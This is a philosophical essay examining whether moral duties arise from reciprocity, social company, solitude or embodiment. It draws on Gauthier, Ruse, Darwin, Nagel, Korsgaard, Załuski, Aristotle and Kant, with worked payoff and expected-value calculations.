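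That last example shows how well the doctrine suits the strong, who decide who counts as weak. It also shows how much depends on the strong being gentle, and for Hume gentleness comes from feeling. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *David Hume*, he held that a being wholly indifferent to human suffering and well-being would have no preference between them. If such a being were also too strong for anyone to resist, neither justice nor humanity would restrain it. Harman's Martians could be like this toward humans and still be honest and even generous with each other.

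One could reply that nobody is strong all the time. A healthy adult was once a baby and may someday be ill, so it is in her interest to support rules that protect people who can't protect themselves. In *Evolutionary Ethics*, the philosopher of biology Michael Ruse (1986) likens morality to a group insurance policy, in which people contribute help to a common pool and draw on it when they need to. Such insurance could cover children and the sick, but it gives nobody a reason to cover those who will never be able to contribute, such as farm animals. Members of a species that never falls ill might not want the policy at all.

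Reciprocity can also protect powerless creatures if they have powerful friends. A trader may leave a dog alone for fear of crossing its owner. But that protection depends on somebody already caring about the dog.

### Gauthier and the trustworthy egoist

A trader that is honest only out of self-interest will send sand instead of goods on the last night of the season, when no further trades depend on its honesty. It values the goods it receives but doesn't care about the other trader for their own sake.

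In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to show that even purely self-interested agents have reason to be better than this. He compared a "straightforward maximiser", which does whatever benefits it most at each moment, with a "constrained maximiser", which keeps fair bargains with others of the same character even when it could gain by cheating. Gauthier assumed that people's characters are translucent: others can judge them more accurately than by guessing, but not perfectly.

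The beach traders show how this works, even if each pair meets only once. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximiser for a constrained one and gets cheated. Anyone who does not cooperate gets 1, so gains and losses can be measured from 1.

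- A constrained maximiser gains 2 whenever it cooperates with another, which happens with probability *rp*, and loses 1 whenever someone cheats it, which happens with probability (1 − *r*)*q*.
- A straightforward maximiser gains 4 whenever it manages to cheat, which happens with probability *rq*.

The trustworthy character therefore does better when 2*rp* − (1 − *r*)*q* > 4*rq*, or

*p* / *q* > 2 + (1 − *r*) / (2*r*).

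*p* must be more than 2.5 times *q* if half the population is trustworthy, and more than 6.5 times *q* if only one in ten is. If traders judge character well and enough of them are trustworthy, a selfish agent that could choose its own character would choose to be trustworthy, and would then send goods even on the last night.

The main objection, which Derek Parfit and others pressed, is that a disposition can be useful to have even when it isn't rational to act on it. A country might deter its enemies by becoming disposed to retaliate with nuclear weapons. If an enemy attacks anyway, retaliating may kill millions and gain nothing, so it isn't sensible even if the disposition was useful before. Similarly, once the trader is sure of the other's goods, it loses 2 by sending its own and gains nothing. Gauthier replied that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to do what the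 disposition requires. I think most readers who start from self-interest will find this hard to accept, because the trader became trustworthy in order to profit, and sending its goods on the last night brings no profit.

Even if Gauthier is right, his agents keep agreements only with partners who have something to offer. He accepted this, and wrote that animals, the unborn and people with severe congenital disabilities fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. He also thought that people who live under fair terms can come to value cooperation for its own sake. Perhaps humans do, but that depends on human feelings, and a selfish mind of another kind might keep every bargain without developing them.

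### Bees with a conscience

Evolution might supply the concern for others that bargaining leaves out. Ruse points out that natural selection could have given humans "superbrains" that calculate the personal benefit of every good deed. But such brains would need a lot of resources and would be too slow to decide whether to save a child from a speeding bus before it hit. Selection instead gave humans the belief that they ought to help, which needs fewer resources. People who have this belief sincerely want to do right, even though it spread because it helped their ancestors reproduce.

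In *The Descent of Man*, Charles Darwin thought it highly probable that any animal with strong social instincts would develop a conscience once its intellect came close to a human's. The social instincts make it enjoy company and feel some sympathy, and a better memory lets it look back on what it has done. Hunger is strong but soon passes and is hard to recall vividly, whereas the wish for others' company and goodwill is always there. So an animal that snatched food from a companion will later remember the theft with discomfort. Once it has language, the others can tell it what they expect, and habit strengthens its obedience.

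Darwin thought that such animals could have different consciences. If humans grew up under exactly the conditions of hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried females would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers," mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would interfere. Humans raised this way would still feel a conflict between a lasting impulse and a passing one, and think of one course as right and the other as wrong.

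The philosopher Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder solution to its population problem. Darwin answered that many human societies had dealt with theirs by killing infant girls. His answer shows that intelligence doesn't guarantee mildness, but Sidgwick's objection still has some force, since some of those societies later gave up the practice. A thoughtful bee might consider whether the hive could raise fewer brothers, but only if killing them already troubled her.

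### Is it wrong on Andromeda?

Ruse went further than Darwin, and bluntly titled a 1985 essay "Is Rape Wrong on Andromeda?" He sets out his reasoning in two papers from the same period. In one of them, *Evolution and Morality* (1984), he argues that human morality is an accident of descent from primates that lived on the savannah. If humans had descended from cave dwellers instead, he argues, they might feel morally bound to eat their children. Termites must eat each other's faeces to recover the parasites they need for digestion, and he suggests that intelligent termites might regard this as one of their highest duties.

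On this theory, whether rape is wrong on Andromeda depends on the moral sense that evolution gave the Andromedans, and there is no further standard by which they could all be mistaken. To argue against such a standard, Ruse imagines two universes that differ only in that one contains an objective morality. Humans evolve in both and develop the same beliefs about right and wrong. The objective morality therefore makes no difference to what anyone believes, and Ruse thinks such a redundant morality would be a contradiction in terms.

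A moral realist who compares morality to mathematics can reject the two-universe thought experiment. No universe could be exactly like ours except that seven isn't prime, and if moral truths are equally necessary, no universe could lack them either. This reply doesn't answer Ruse's examples of alien moral codes, though, because they concern what other creatures would believe, and those beliefs could be false even if moral truths are necessary.

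A Kantian might say that the termites share our morality and apply it to a different digestive system, since humans also have a duty to keep themselves alive. Ruse anticipates this objection and offers a harder case, a society whose members hate each other and think they ought to. Because each knows that the rest hate him, they cooperate warily and grant each other liberties, much as the rival superpowers did in the 1980s. They might end up with rules very like ours, but Ruse denies that these rules would be moral, because everyone would follow them out of self-interest.

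The haters are like Gauthier's bargainers, but without the friendly manners. Someone who studied only their laws could mistake them for decent people. The difference would appear when one of them became too weak for the others to fear.

Others think Ruse exaggerates how far moralities could differ. The historian Robert Richards accepts that human morality evolved much as Darwin proposed, but in *The Fermi Paradox in Evolutionary Ethics* (2019) he argues, against Ruse and the biologist E. O. Wilson, that an alien race with a radically different moral system is impossible. The philosopher Holmes Rolston, in *Terrestrial and extraterrestrial altruism*, suggests that the Golden Rule may be as universally true as the theory of relativity, and that asking extraterrestrials whether one should keep promises may be a more revealing test than asking them the value of pi.

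The repeated game gives Rolston reason to be optimistic about promises, because creatures that never kept them would lose the benefits of trade. The Golden Rule is more demanding because it requires the strong to treat the weak as they would want to be treated if they were weak, and patience alone gives the strong no reason to do that.

### Sixty societies, one species

The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and two colleagues, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse, looked for common ground among human moralities in *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019). They started from the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derived seven kinds of behaviour that people everywhere should consider good:

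- helping family
- helping one's group
- returning favours
- being brave
- deferring to superiors
- dividing disputed resources fairly
- respecting what others already possess

They then searched anthropologists' accounts of 60 societies around the world for passages that showed how people judged these behaviours. Of the 962 judgements they found, 961 were favourable. The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where people admired a man who stole openly because it showed that he wasn't afraid of anyone. Courage seems to have outweighed respect for property in that case, and both are on the list.

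This is strong evidence that humans broadly agree that these seven behaviours are good. It is weaker evidence about how people rank them, and many moral disagreements are about ranking, such as whether a judge should favour her brother. The researchers looked only for these seven behaviours, so the study does not measure how much of each society's morality lies outside them.

Evidence from 60 human societies can't settle what other species would think, because people in all 60 inherited the same basic emotions from the same ancestors and raise children who stay helpless for years. Concluding otherwise would be like examining people in 60 countries, finding that they all have backbones, and inferring that all animals do. Researchers so far have only one intelligent species to study, and they would need several that had evolved independently to separate the effects of social life from those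 of human descent.

Darwin's bees suggest that family duties are among the items on the list that other social minds might not share. The bees would approve of serving the group, but they would not think that a sister must spare her brother. A species that reproduces differently from us could have very different family duties and still hold much the same views on returning favours.

### The Babyeaters

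Yudkowsky's story "Three Worlds Collide" (2009) takes this thought to an extreme. Its human characters meet the Babyeaters, crystalline, insect-like aliens who eat most of their own children, although the children are conscious and suffer. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes the practice as central to the aliens' morality. They endorse it on reflection and kept it when they could have changed it, and their word for "good" translates as "to eat children."

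In the story, the Babyeaters' distant ancestors produced far more young than they could feed. A parent who secretly spared its own young was using up food that belonged to everyone, so the tribe came to see eating one's own young as the model of unselfishness. The Babyeaters have reciprocity, shared sacrifice and a horror of cheats. They would probably endorse most of the items on Curry's list, and their treatment of children follows from the values they share with us.

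Invented aliens prove little by themselves. Kracher (2006), in *Meta-Humans and Metanoia*, proposes two conditions for drawing moral conclusions from them. The story must be detailed enough for readers to understand the circumstances of the aliens' choices, and the aliens must be possible, or nearly so, in our universe. Kracher thinks the sinless aliens in C. S. Lewis's novels fail the second condition because evolution could not have produced them.

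The Babyeaters meet the first condition fairly well. The second is harder to judge. Plenty of animals eat their young, including a mother crab Carlsmith mentions, but the crab isn't making a sacrifice for other crabs. Selection usually favours parents who cheat on behalf of their own young, so the tribe would have had to catch and punish cheats very reliably for a long time. The Babyeaters therefore show that an alien ethic can be coherent and social and still appal us, but not that one like it is likely to exist.

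### What company makes common

Minds that meet repeatedly, remember each other and can withdraw their help have good reason to return favours and punish cheats. Where fighting is damaging, they also have reason to settle on some rule about who owns what. These incentives don't depend on being human, so if "morality" means rules of this kind, a large share of social minds probably have a morality. Viliam_Bur's inference would then fail for them, much as it fails when *q* is 0.5.

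The incentives don't determine how the minds divide what they gain or whether they care about their partners. They do least to determine who deserves moral concern. Darwin observed that social animals feel sympathy for members of their own community but not for their whole species. Ruse expects human obligation to weaken in a similar way, from children to acquaintances to strangers, and to disappear toward people who never give anything back. He doubts that many people really believe they owe as much to a distant child as to their own.

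Yet some people send money to children they will never meet, and others campaign for hens, which will not reciprocate. These people may be acting on a feeling that has spread beyond its original objects, or on an argument they could not answer. Whatever their motive, another species could have a long and orderly social life without it.

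## Is a mind that is alone, or believes it is alone, free of moral duties?

Trade, promises and punishment all require someone else, and even TheAncientGeek granted that a mind that believes it is all that exists would have little use for morality. But that belief could be wrong, and a mind that knows others exist can still ignore them.

An astronaut who has outlived everyone else in the universe is alone, while a feverish patient who takes the nurses for hallucinations only believes he is. A landlord may know that his tenants feel the cold but give this no weight when he decides whether to mend their boiler. Some philosophers have compared people like the landlord to solipsists, who believe that only their own mind exists, though he does not believe this.

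### Duties in an empty world

In *Solipsism and ethics*, Wojciech Załuski (2020) asked what duties a person would have if solipsism were true. His solipsist sees and hears what seem to be other people, as a dreamer does, but nobody is there. For a consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, hitting one of these figures harms no one, so the solipsist has duties only to himself. Virtue ethics, which starts from good and bad character, leaves him with more duties, because hitting the figures could make him cruel. Załuski doubts that Kantian ethics leaves him with as many, even though it judges the will behind an act and not the effects, because he doubts that good will towards others makes sense when there are no others.

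He also considers a world in which other people exist only while the solipsist perceives them. If they are as real as he is during that time, a consequentialist would say that the solipsist has the usual duties to them while they are in the room, but may spread any gossip about them once they leave. This seems too permissive, since they may come back and find their reputations ruined.

The argument from virtue depends on the factual claim that mistreating unreal people makes a person cruel, and it might not if he knows they are unreal. Many people shoot imaginary soldiers in video games and are gentle in real life. If cruelty is a fault because it leads people to hurt others, it is also unclear why it would be a fault in someone who will never meet anything that can suffer. A defender of virtue ethics can answer that cruelty also spoils the cruel person's own life. But then the solipsist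 spares the unreal people for his own sake, as Załuski recognises when he counts these duties as duties to oneself.

The astronaut may still have duties under consequentialism. A utilitarian wants as much happiness as possible, whoever has it, so the astronaut's own happiness still counts when nobody else is left. He would do wrong if he made himself miserable for no reason.

Some philosophers also think that things can have value whether or not anybody takes an interest in them. Christine Korsgaard (1993) rejects this view in *The Reasons We Can Share*. She explains that such values would exist, as the sun does, even in a world with no creatures able to respond to them. In 1973 Richard Routley imagined the last man on Earth spending his final days painlessly destroying every living thing he could. Many people feel this would be wrong. If they would still feel so when only forests were left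 to burn, they think a mind can have duties even when no other mind could benefit.

The astronaut's duties to other people have not lapsed either. Like the castaway with nobody to steal from, he just has no occasion to keep or break them. If a survivor radios for help tomorrow, the ordinary duty to rescue applies to him at once. Any duties to himself would be different, because he could keep or break them every day.

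### Owing something to oneself

A duty about how someone treats himself can still be owed to someone else. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself*, someone promises a friend that he will stop wearing tacky hats. The duty is about what he himself wears, but he owes it to the friend. The astronaut has no friends left, so if he has a duty to look after himself, he owes it either to himself or to nobody.

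The philosopher Marcus Singer argued in 1959 that people cannot owe themselves anything. He relied on three claims:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, then B can give it up and release A from the duty.
3. No one can release himself from a duty.

If someone owed himself five dollars, he could cancel the debt whenever he liked, so Singer would say it was never a debt. Thomas Hobbes had made the same point about a sovereign who can repeal any law that troubles him: "he is free, that can be free when he will."

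Kant noticed the difficulty in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), but he thought that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all. In his view, other people can have a claim on someone only through a law that his own reason lays down, so he must be able to bind himself. Kant's solution was to consider a person both as a free, rational being who imposes the duty and as a creature with senses and appetites who is subject to it.

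This doesn't help if the rational being can cancel the duty at will. Many Kantians therefore distinguish duties that others may enforce, such as paying a debt, from duties to care about something because it matters. A creditor can cancel a debt, but your neighbours can't release you from the duty to love them, because they can't choose to stop mattering. The astronaut can't choose to stop mattering either.

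Jens Timmermann, in *Kantian duties to the self explained and defended* (2006), stresses that duties to oneself are different from advice about staying healthy or happy. Getting very drunk is imprudent, especially for someone flying an aeroplane, but imprudence alone breaks no moral law. A Kantian who objects to the astronaut's drinking needs a different reason, perhaps that it shows contempt for his own power to reason and choose, even if he enjoys it and has nowhere left to go.

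Daniel Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself* (2020), thinks that what these Kantians defend is closer to moral advice than to duty, because people can legitimately demand that others do their duty, and sometimes force them to. He would rather say that a person can release himself from a duty but is bound by it until he does. A student enrolled in a class, for example, has to attend until she signs a form to drop it. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had given the same answer to Hobbes, arguing that the sovereign must obey the law until he repeals it.

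The philosopher Paul Schofield objects that having a duty partly means being unable to escape it by an act of will. If deciding to break a duty is enough to cancel it, the duty never stops anybody. He thinks people owe things to themselves at later times. A young smoker can't release himself from the duty not to give himself lung cancer, because he doesn't yet have the point of view of the man who will have it. Schofield would also say that a young socialist wrongs himself if he ties up his fortune so that he can't give it to conservative causes when he is older.

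Muñoz replies that Schofield's reasoning would forbid a sensible trip to the dentist. Someone who agrees to have his wisdom teeth out imposes an unpleasant hour on himself, and on Schofield's view he can't consent to it in advance. Schofield could say that the patient will be glad of the operation a year later. But then what matters is how his life goes as a whole, and his refusal in the dentist's chair is no longer enough to make the operation wrong.

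Muñoz's account needs to explain how a duty to oneself can rule anything out. Yuliya Kanygina proposes that people can release themselves from that duty only by a decision that is really their own. Her example is Linda, a diabetic who knows the risks, craves cake, and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. Linda hasn't thought about it seriously enough to release herself, so her later guilt is appropriate. We already treat consent between people this way, since a surgeon can't rely on a confused patient's consent. On this view, the astronaut may give up his health for a good reason, but not just because he is sulking.

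Singer would probably say that this is just good sense under a grander name. But he would also have to say that the astronaut could not wrong himself, however degradingly he treated himself. People who find that incredible have some reason to doubt one of Singer's three claims. His critics all assume a mind that has interests, or at least a dignity that can be insulted. Most of their arguments would hardly apply to a neutral mind with no values of its own, no future it cared about and no capacity to suffer.

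### Believing wrongly that one is alone

Suppose the feverish patient throws a water jug at what he takes for a hallucination and hits a nurse. His belief gives him an excuse, but she is still hurt, and the rule against hurting her applied to him all along. Załuski says something similar about small children, who may give their parents the presents they would like themselves because they cannot yet fully take another person's point of view. He calls this a kind of solipsism and doesn't blame them for it.

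How good the excuse is depends on where the belief came from. The patient, whose belief came from a fever, has a much better excuse than a man would have if he had talked himself into thinking that strangers weren't real because believing this saved him money.

Few people in this position would be certain that they were alone. Załuski asks how someone should act if he thinks solipsism *may* be true, and recommends behaving as if it were false, because the worst mistake would be to mistreat people who turned out to be real. Suppose an act gains the agent 1 unit and costs other people 1,000 units if they exist. Let *c* be the agent's credence that they exist, meaning how probable he thinks it is. The expected value of acting is then

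1 − 1,000*c*,

and the expected value of refraining is 0. So refraining is better whenever *c* is greater than 0.001. Even an agent who was 99.8% sure that he was alone should refrain, because acting would then have an expected value of 1 − 2 = −1.

If the agent has no idea how probable it is that others exist, he can't do this calculation. Załuski mentions the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The worst result of acting is −999 and the worst result of refraining is 0, so under this rule he should refrain. The same would be true however far-fetched the danger was, and a person who always followed the rule could hardly pick a daisy, because the daisy might be able to suffer.

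The expected-value calculation is more reasonable, but it gives equal weight to a unit of harm to others and a unit of gain to the agent. If he instead multiplies every harm to others by a weight *w*, the expected value of acting becomes 1 − 1,000*wc*, and the threshold changes.

| Weight *w* given to others | Refraining is better when *c* is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 0.1 |
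| 0.001 | never (a tie if *c* is 1) |
| 0 | never |

So the calculation influences only an agent who already gives others some weight. If *w* is 0, acting is worth 1 to him whether he is sure that other people exist or sure that they don't. Załuski's advice has the same limit, because it depends on the agent agreeing that treating real people badly is bad.

Załuski also discusses the view that other people exist but nobody can know their minds. One could argue that each person should then look after only his own interests, since they are the only ones he knows about. Załuski calls this argument controversial and doesn't decide the matter. But ignorance is often a reason to take more care. For example, a porter who doesn't know what is in a parcel has a reason to handle it carefully.

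The landlord's credence that his tenants exist is as close to 1 as anybody's, but his *w* is 0. If he is making a mistake, more evidence about his tenants wouldn't correct it.

### Nagel's practical solipsist

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel tried to show that someone like the landlord is irrational. Such a person believes that other people are real but reasons about what to do as if they were not, which Nagel called practical solipsism.

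Korsgaard illustrates the central idea with someone who is tormenting a stranger. The stranger asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" Nagel thinks the tormentor should see that he would resent it, not just dislike it, and would think that whoever was hurting him had a reason to stop. But to a stranger, he is just some person. So he already believes that a person's pain gives other people a reason to stop causing it, and he must accept that the stranger's pain gives him one.

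This version of the argument depends on the resentment. Ruse's society of haters, who expect only hostility from each other, might want the pain to stop without thinking that anyone else had a reason to stop it. Nagel's full argument is meant to apply to them too.

The argument relies on a distinction between two kinds of reason. If the landlord turns up his own heating because it will make *him* warm, his reason is what Nagel calls "subjective", because it refers to the person who has it. If he does it because it will make *someone* warm, his reason is "objective", and anyone who can help has the same reason. Philosophers now usually call these reasons "agent-relative" and "agent-neutral". The argument can be set out in seven steps.

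1. Anyone who is not a solipsist thinks of himself as one person among others who are equally real.
2. So he must be able to restate whatever he judges about himself from an impersonal standpoint, which describes the world without marking which person he is, and the restatement must keep its full content.
3. When he judges "I have a reason to turn up my heating", he accepts a justification for doing it, and this can move him to act. Nagel calls this the judgement's motivational content.
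4. So when he judges impersonally that a certain person has a reason to turn up that person's heating, this must have the same motivational content.
5. If the reason is subjective, the impersonal judgement has no such content. It justifies nothing for him until he adds that he is the person in question.
6. So if he accepts purely subjective reasons, he cannot fully accept, about himself as one person among many, what he accepts in the first person. This split, which Nagel calls dissociation, makes him a practical solipsist.
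7. So anyone who wants to avoid practical solipsism must accept only objective reasons.

If the argument works, the landlord's reason for keeping himself warm is equally a reason to mend the boiler. The argument would also apply well beyond selfishness, because a mother's special reason to help her own child is subjective too.

The argument would also apply to a mind that is alone. In a passage quoted in Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Nagel says that avoiding solipsism requires a conception of other people like oneself, "not necessarily the belief that there are any". Even the astronaut would have to think that anybody, if there were anybody, would have a reason to relieve his toothache. He would be committed to helping the survivor on the radio even before he heard from her.

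### Sturgeon's criticism and Nagel's retreat

In 1974 the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon published a long reply. William Thomas reconstructs the exchange in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* (2026), and thinks the reply's most damaging point concerns what people may remember when they take up the impersonal standpoint.

In Sturgeon's baseball example, a player judges, in impersonal terms, that the runner on first base has a reason to try to steal second. He thinks the reason is purely subjective and so doesn't apply to anyone else. But he also knows that he is the runner, so the judgement can move him to run. Subjective reasons can therefore pass Nagel's test if the player may use his knowledge of who he is.

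Nagel could forbid him to use this information, since the impersonal standpoint leaves it out. But then objective reasons fail the test as well. Suppose a passer-by judges that everyone has a reason to help a man who has collapsed. On Sturgeon's reading of Nagel, this judgement motivates her only if she can conclude that *she* has a reason to help, and she can't conclude that from a strictly impersonal standpoint, because it leaves out which person she is. So a test strict enough to rule out selfish reasons rules out every other judgement about reasons too.

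Nagel gradually weakened his claim. In a postscript to the book, he wrote that the argument showed only that every subjective reason has a corresponding objective one, and that the subjective reason may keep some force of its own. The landlord would then have a reason to keep his tenants warm, but he could give extra weight to his own comfort. By the time of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel thought that some subjective reasons had no objective counterpart. Someone who longs to climb Kilimanjaro may have a good reason to do it even if no one else has a reason to help.

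Accounts of why Nagel changed his mind differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* credits Sturgeon's objections, and adds that Nagel may have given up too soon. Korsgaard thinks he was moved by a complaint that Bernard Williams and others had made against utilitarianism, that a completely impartial morality leaves people too little room for their own lives. Both may be right. Nagel still wrote in 1986 that "suffering is a bad thing, period, and not just for the sufferer." So even on his later view the landlord is ignoring a reason, but Nagel no longer claimed to derive this from the landlord's belief that his tenants are real.

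### Is indifference a kind of solipsism?

Piper questions whether dissociation amounts to solipsism. A person may firmly believe that somebody ought to clean up the garbage in the neighbourhood, yet feel no urge to do it until she adds that she is that somebody. She sees herself as herself and other people as "someone", which is the split that Nagel describes. Yet she may feel strong sympathy for her neighbours and be vividly aware that they are real. Piper accepts Nagel's weaker claim that a person who takes up an impersonal standpoint on herself can't easily be a solipsist, but it doesn't follow that a person who fails to take it up is one.

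People much nastier than Piper's neighbour also believe in other minds. Załuski points out that an arrogant man compares himself with others, so he must recognise that they exist. But Załuski counts the extreme egoism of the Marquis de Sade as a form of solipsism. That seems doubtful, because a man who enjoys his victim's pain has to believe that the victim feels it.

Stuart Rachels (2002), in *Nagelian arguments against egoism*, examined several arguments from Nagel's work and found that all but one fail utterly. The exception appeals to introspection. Someone in pain seems to have a reason to end it that doesn't depend on the pain being his. Rachels thinks this gives some grounds for rejecting egoism. The evidence is hard to assess, however, because people can introspect only their own pains, so they can't check whether the reason is still there when the pain is someone else's. Brian Powell,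 in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, goes further than Rachels and argues that any argument of Nagel's kind must fail.

### The observer who controls everyone

Thomas, an undergraduate at Trinity College, Cambridge, set out to revive Nagel's argument in the spring of 2026. He thinks that the argument failed because it required people to forget who they are, and that they can reach the same conclusion without forgetting anything.

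He imagines an observer who is nobody in particular, controls what everyone does, and knows every fact about the world, including exactly what each person's experience is like. The observer has no reason to make person A put her own happiness before person B's. A feels that her happiness is *hers*, but B feels the same about his, and the observer knows that both feelings are equally real.

Now the observer jumps into one of these minds at random and finds itself in A's. Thomas says that it has learned nothing, even if it seems to have discovered that A's happiness will now be its own. It already knew that A experiences being A, so it has no new reason to favour A. Being A does determine which actions are available, because A can move only her own body, and it is often efficient for people to feed and wash themselves. But the thought "it's mine" gives her no further reason to favour herself.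 If B's experiences were not real, that would be a reason to put A first, which is why Thomas thinks that selfish reasons make sense only for a solipsist.

The claim that the observer learns nothing is controversial. In 1979 the philosopher David Lewis imagined two gods who know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and the other on the coldest. Lewis thought that each god might still not know which of the two he was. If so, each could still learn something that is not another fact about the world, and so could Thomas's observer.

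Even if Thomas is right about information, an egoist can accept his thought experiment. She holds that each person has a reason to promote their own happiness. The observer's list included from the start the fact that this happiness belongs to A, and the egoist thinks this fact gives A a reason that it doesn't give B. Her view doesn't require the observer to discover a new fact when he jumps. Similarly, someone who knows everything about a game of chess knows that White has a reason to attack the black king and Black has a reason to defend it, but doesn't conclude that both players should want the same result.

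Suppose two patients are in equal pain, with a single dose of painkiller equally within reach of both. Each has read both charts but doesn't know which patient she is. Thomas has to say that when one finds out, she gains no reason to prefer that the dose go to her. Most people would find that hard to believe. He could answer that this preference is what he is arguing against, so it would be unfair to use it as evidence. But he still needs a reason for giving it up that an egoist would accept.

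Treating people equally is also different from caring about them. Thomas says that his observer promotes everyone's interests equally only because it has no reason to do otherwise, and he is careful not to say that it has a reason to promote them. But then it has no reason to promote anyone's interests at all, and it could let everybody freeze without favouring anyone.

### Are reasons public?

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Korsgaard gave a different argument that other people's reasons have a claim on us. The argument is part of a larger theory about what it is to be an agent, and she modelled it on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against private language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language*, a private language in his sense is one that only its inventor could understand, because nobody else could have access to the things that give its words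 their meaning.

Wittgenstein imagined a man who writes "S" in his diary whenever he has a certain sensation. If only his own impression determines whether he has used "S" correctly, then whatever seems right to him is right, and there is no such thing as using it correctly. Korsgaard applies the same argument to reasons. Someone who has a reason can go wrong by ignoring it, and she argues that this cannot be an entirely private matter. She concludes that reasons, like the meanings of words, are public by nature.

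Korsgaard finds evidence of this in ordinary conversation. A student asks to see her teacher now, but he says he has to finish a letter and suggests tomorrow at three. She agrees. They reason together, and each takes the other's reasons into account rather than treating them as mere facts about someone else's psychology. Korsgaard also points out that people who know a language can't hear it as mere noise. When a victim cries out to his tormentor to stop, the tormentor hears a reason to stop, even if he goes on.

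The usual reply is that this shows only that reasons can be shared, not that they are. Two shoppers who want the last loaf can each understand why the other wants it. Their reasons are public in the sense that either could explain hers, but this doesn't give either shopper a reason to help the other get the bread. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on reasons distinguishes reasons that one agent can communicate to another from reasons that automatically give everyone else a reason to help, and notes that the two are easily confused.

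The teacher and student adjust to each other's plans, but they both want to meet and are reasonably polite. Two generals negotiating a ceasefire may understand each other's reasons just as well and use that understanding to plan the next attack.

Wittgenstein's argument also has less bearing on solitude than it might seem to. A castaway who keeps a diary in his own shorthand is not using a private language in Wittgenstein's sense, because a rescuer could learn it. Similarly, another person could understand the astronaut's reasons for tending his plants, even though no such person exists. Korsgaard's 1993 paper requires only that the self could *in principle* share its reasons with others. So her argument doesn't imply that a lone mind has no reasons, but on this reading it doesn't give the landlord any new ones.

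Some critics also doubt that Korsgaard should rely on Wittgenstein. Joshua Gert (2013), in *Wittgenstein, Korsgaard and the Publicity of Reasons*, observes that Wittgenstein tried to play down the first-person perspective, whereas Korsgaard makes it central. Gert does think the private language argument has some implications for reasons. Deryck Beyleveld, in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*, calls her appeal to that argument "misdirected and unnecessary". He thinks the philosopher Alan Gewirth had a better way to show that morality binds every agent.

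In a note to the 1993 paper, Korsgaard acknowledged that her account there explains what follows from recognising someone as a person, but not why anyone must do so. The landlord does recognise his tenants as people, so her account at least applies to someone in his position. The feverish patient hears the nurse tell him to put down the jug but thinks he is imagining it, so he doesn't recognise the nurse as a person, and the account doesn't explain why he must.

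## Does morality depend on having a body, needs or feelings?

The landlord, his tenants and the feverish patient can all feel cold, fall ill and get hurt, and many human duties protect people from such things. Philosophers dispute whether a disembodied mind could exist. In McKeown and Lawrence's *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (2021), a published debate, Alex McKeown argues that nothing exists outside the physical world, minds included, and even David Lawrence, who takes the other side, doubts that a mind could exist apart from it. But if a disembodied mind could exist, it might not need protection from cold, illness or injury.

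A mind might need nothing to keep itself going, be safe from any harm, have no power to affect anyone else, or feel nothing. Any of these can be true without the others. A ghost who grieves for his children but can't move anything has feelings but no power. A program that moves money between bank accounts may have power without feelings. The gods of Greek myth had strong feelings and could destroy a city. So an argument about one of these kinds of mind may not apply to another.

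### Gods who return deposits

In Book 10 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle uses the gods to argue that the happiest life is one of contemplation. Everyone assumes that the gods are happier than anyone else, so he asks what they do. He thinks it would be absurd for them to act justly by making contracts and returning deposits, and just as odd for them to face danger bravely. They can't be generous, because it would be strange for them to have money and they would have no one to give it to. Praising their self-control would be tasteless, because they have no bad desires to control. Yet nobody thinks they are asleep, so only contemplation is left.

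Aristotle concludes that the moral virtues are human. They involve the feelings, and some seem to arise from the body. They also require material resources, since a generous person needs something to give and a just person needs money to repay debts.

None of this implies that the gods may do as they like. Like the castaway, they have no occasion to be honest about deposits because nobody has left them any. A god who did accept a deposit might still have to return it. Aristotle also chose examples of justice that suit his case. A little later he says that if the gods care about human affairs, they would reasonably reward people who cultivate their understanding. But a god who gives out rewards could give them to the wrong people, and this kind of fairness requires only that the god's decisions affect somebody.

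Alasdair MacIntyre made a stronger case for the moral importance of need in *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999), where he retracted his earlier view that ethics could do without biology. Babies die unless somebody feeds them, and they learn to reason only if adults teach them to question what they happen to want. Illness and old age make people dependent again. MacIntyre argues that people therefore need virtues of "acknowledged dependence" as well as the virtues that help them think for themselves. One is generosity that expects nothing in return. A woman whose parents nursed her through infancy may pass on what she received by caring for a stranger's disabled child, who will never be able to repay her. Another is the ability to accept help gracefully. Aristotle admired the great-souled man, who is ashamed to receive benefits, but MacIntyre thinks this man deceives himself about how self-sufficient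 he is.

A mind that had never needed anybody would have received no care to pass on and would have no help to accept. It might still have a reason to give help, because the disabled child's need is just as great if the person who could meet it has never been ill. MacIntyre could answer that such a mind would help clumsily or condescendingly. That is plausible, but the mind could have a duty to help even if it would do so badly.

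### A will that never hears an order

Kant also thought that a perfect being would not experience morality as humans do. In the *Groundwork* he describes a "holy will", such as God's, which by nature always wants what the moral law requires. The law applies to it just as it does to humans, but never as a command. "Ought is here out of place," he writes, because a command makes sense only for a will that might do otherwise.

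A club treasurer who is short of money may have to tell herself firmly to leave the cash box alone. Her successor never thinks of taking the cash and doesn't need telling. The same rule applies to both of them, though only the first treasurer feels it as an order. (For Kant the second treasurer's will still isn't holy, since any human being could be tempted by something.)

Kant and Aristotle would disagree about a god who lied to a general through an oracle. Aristotle would presumably find the story absurd. Kant would say that the god had broken the moral law and so did not have a holy will.

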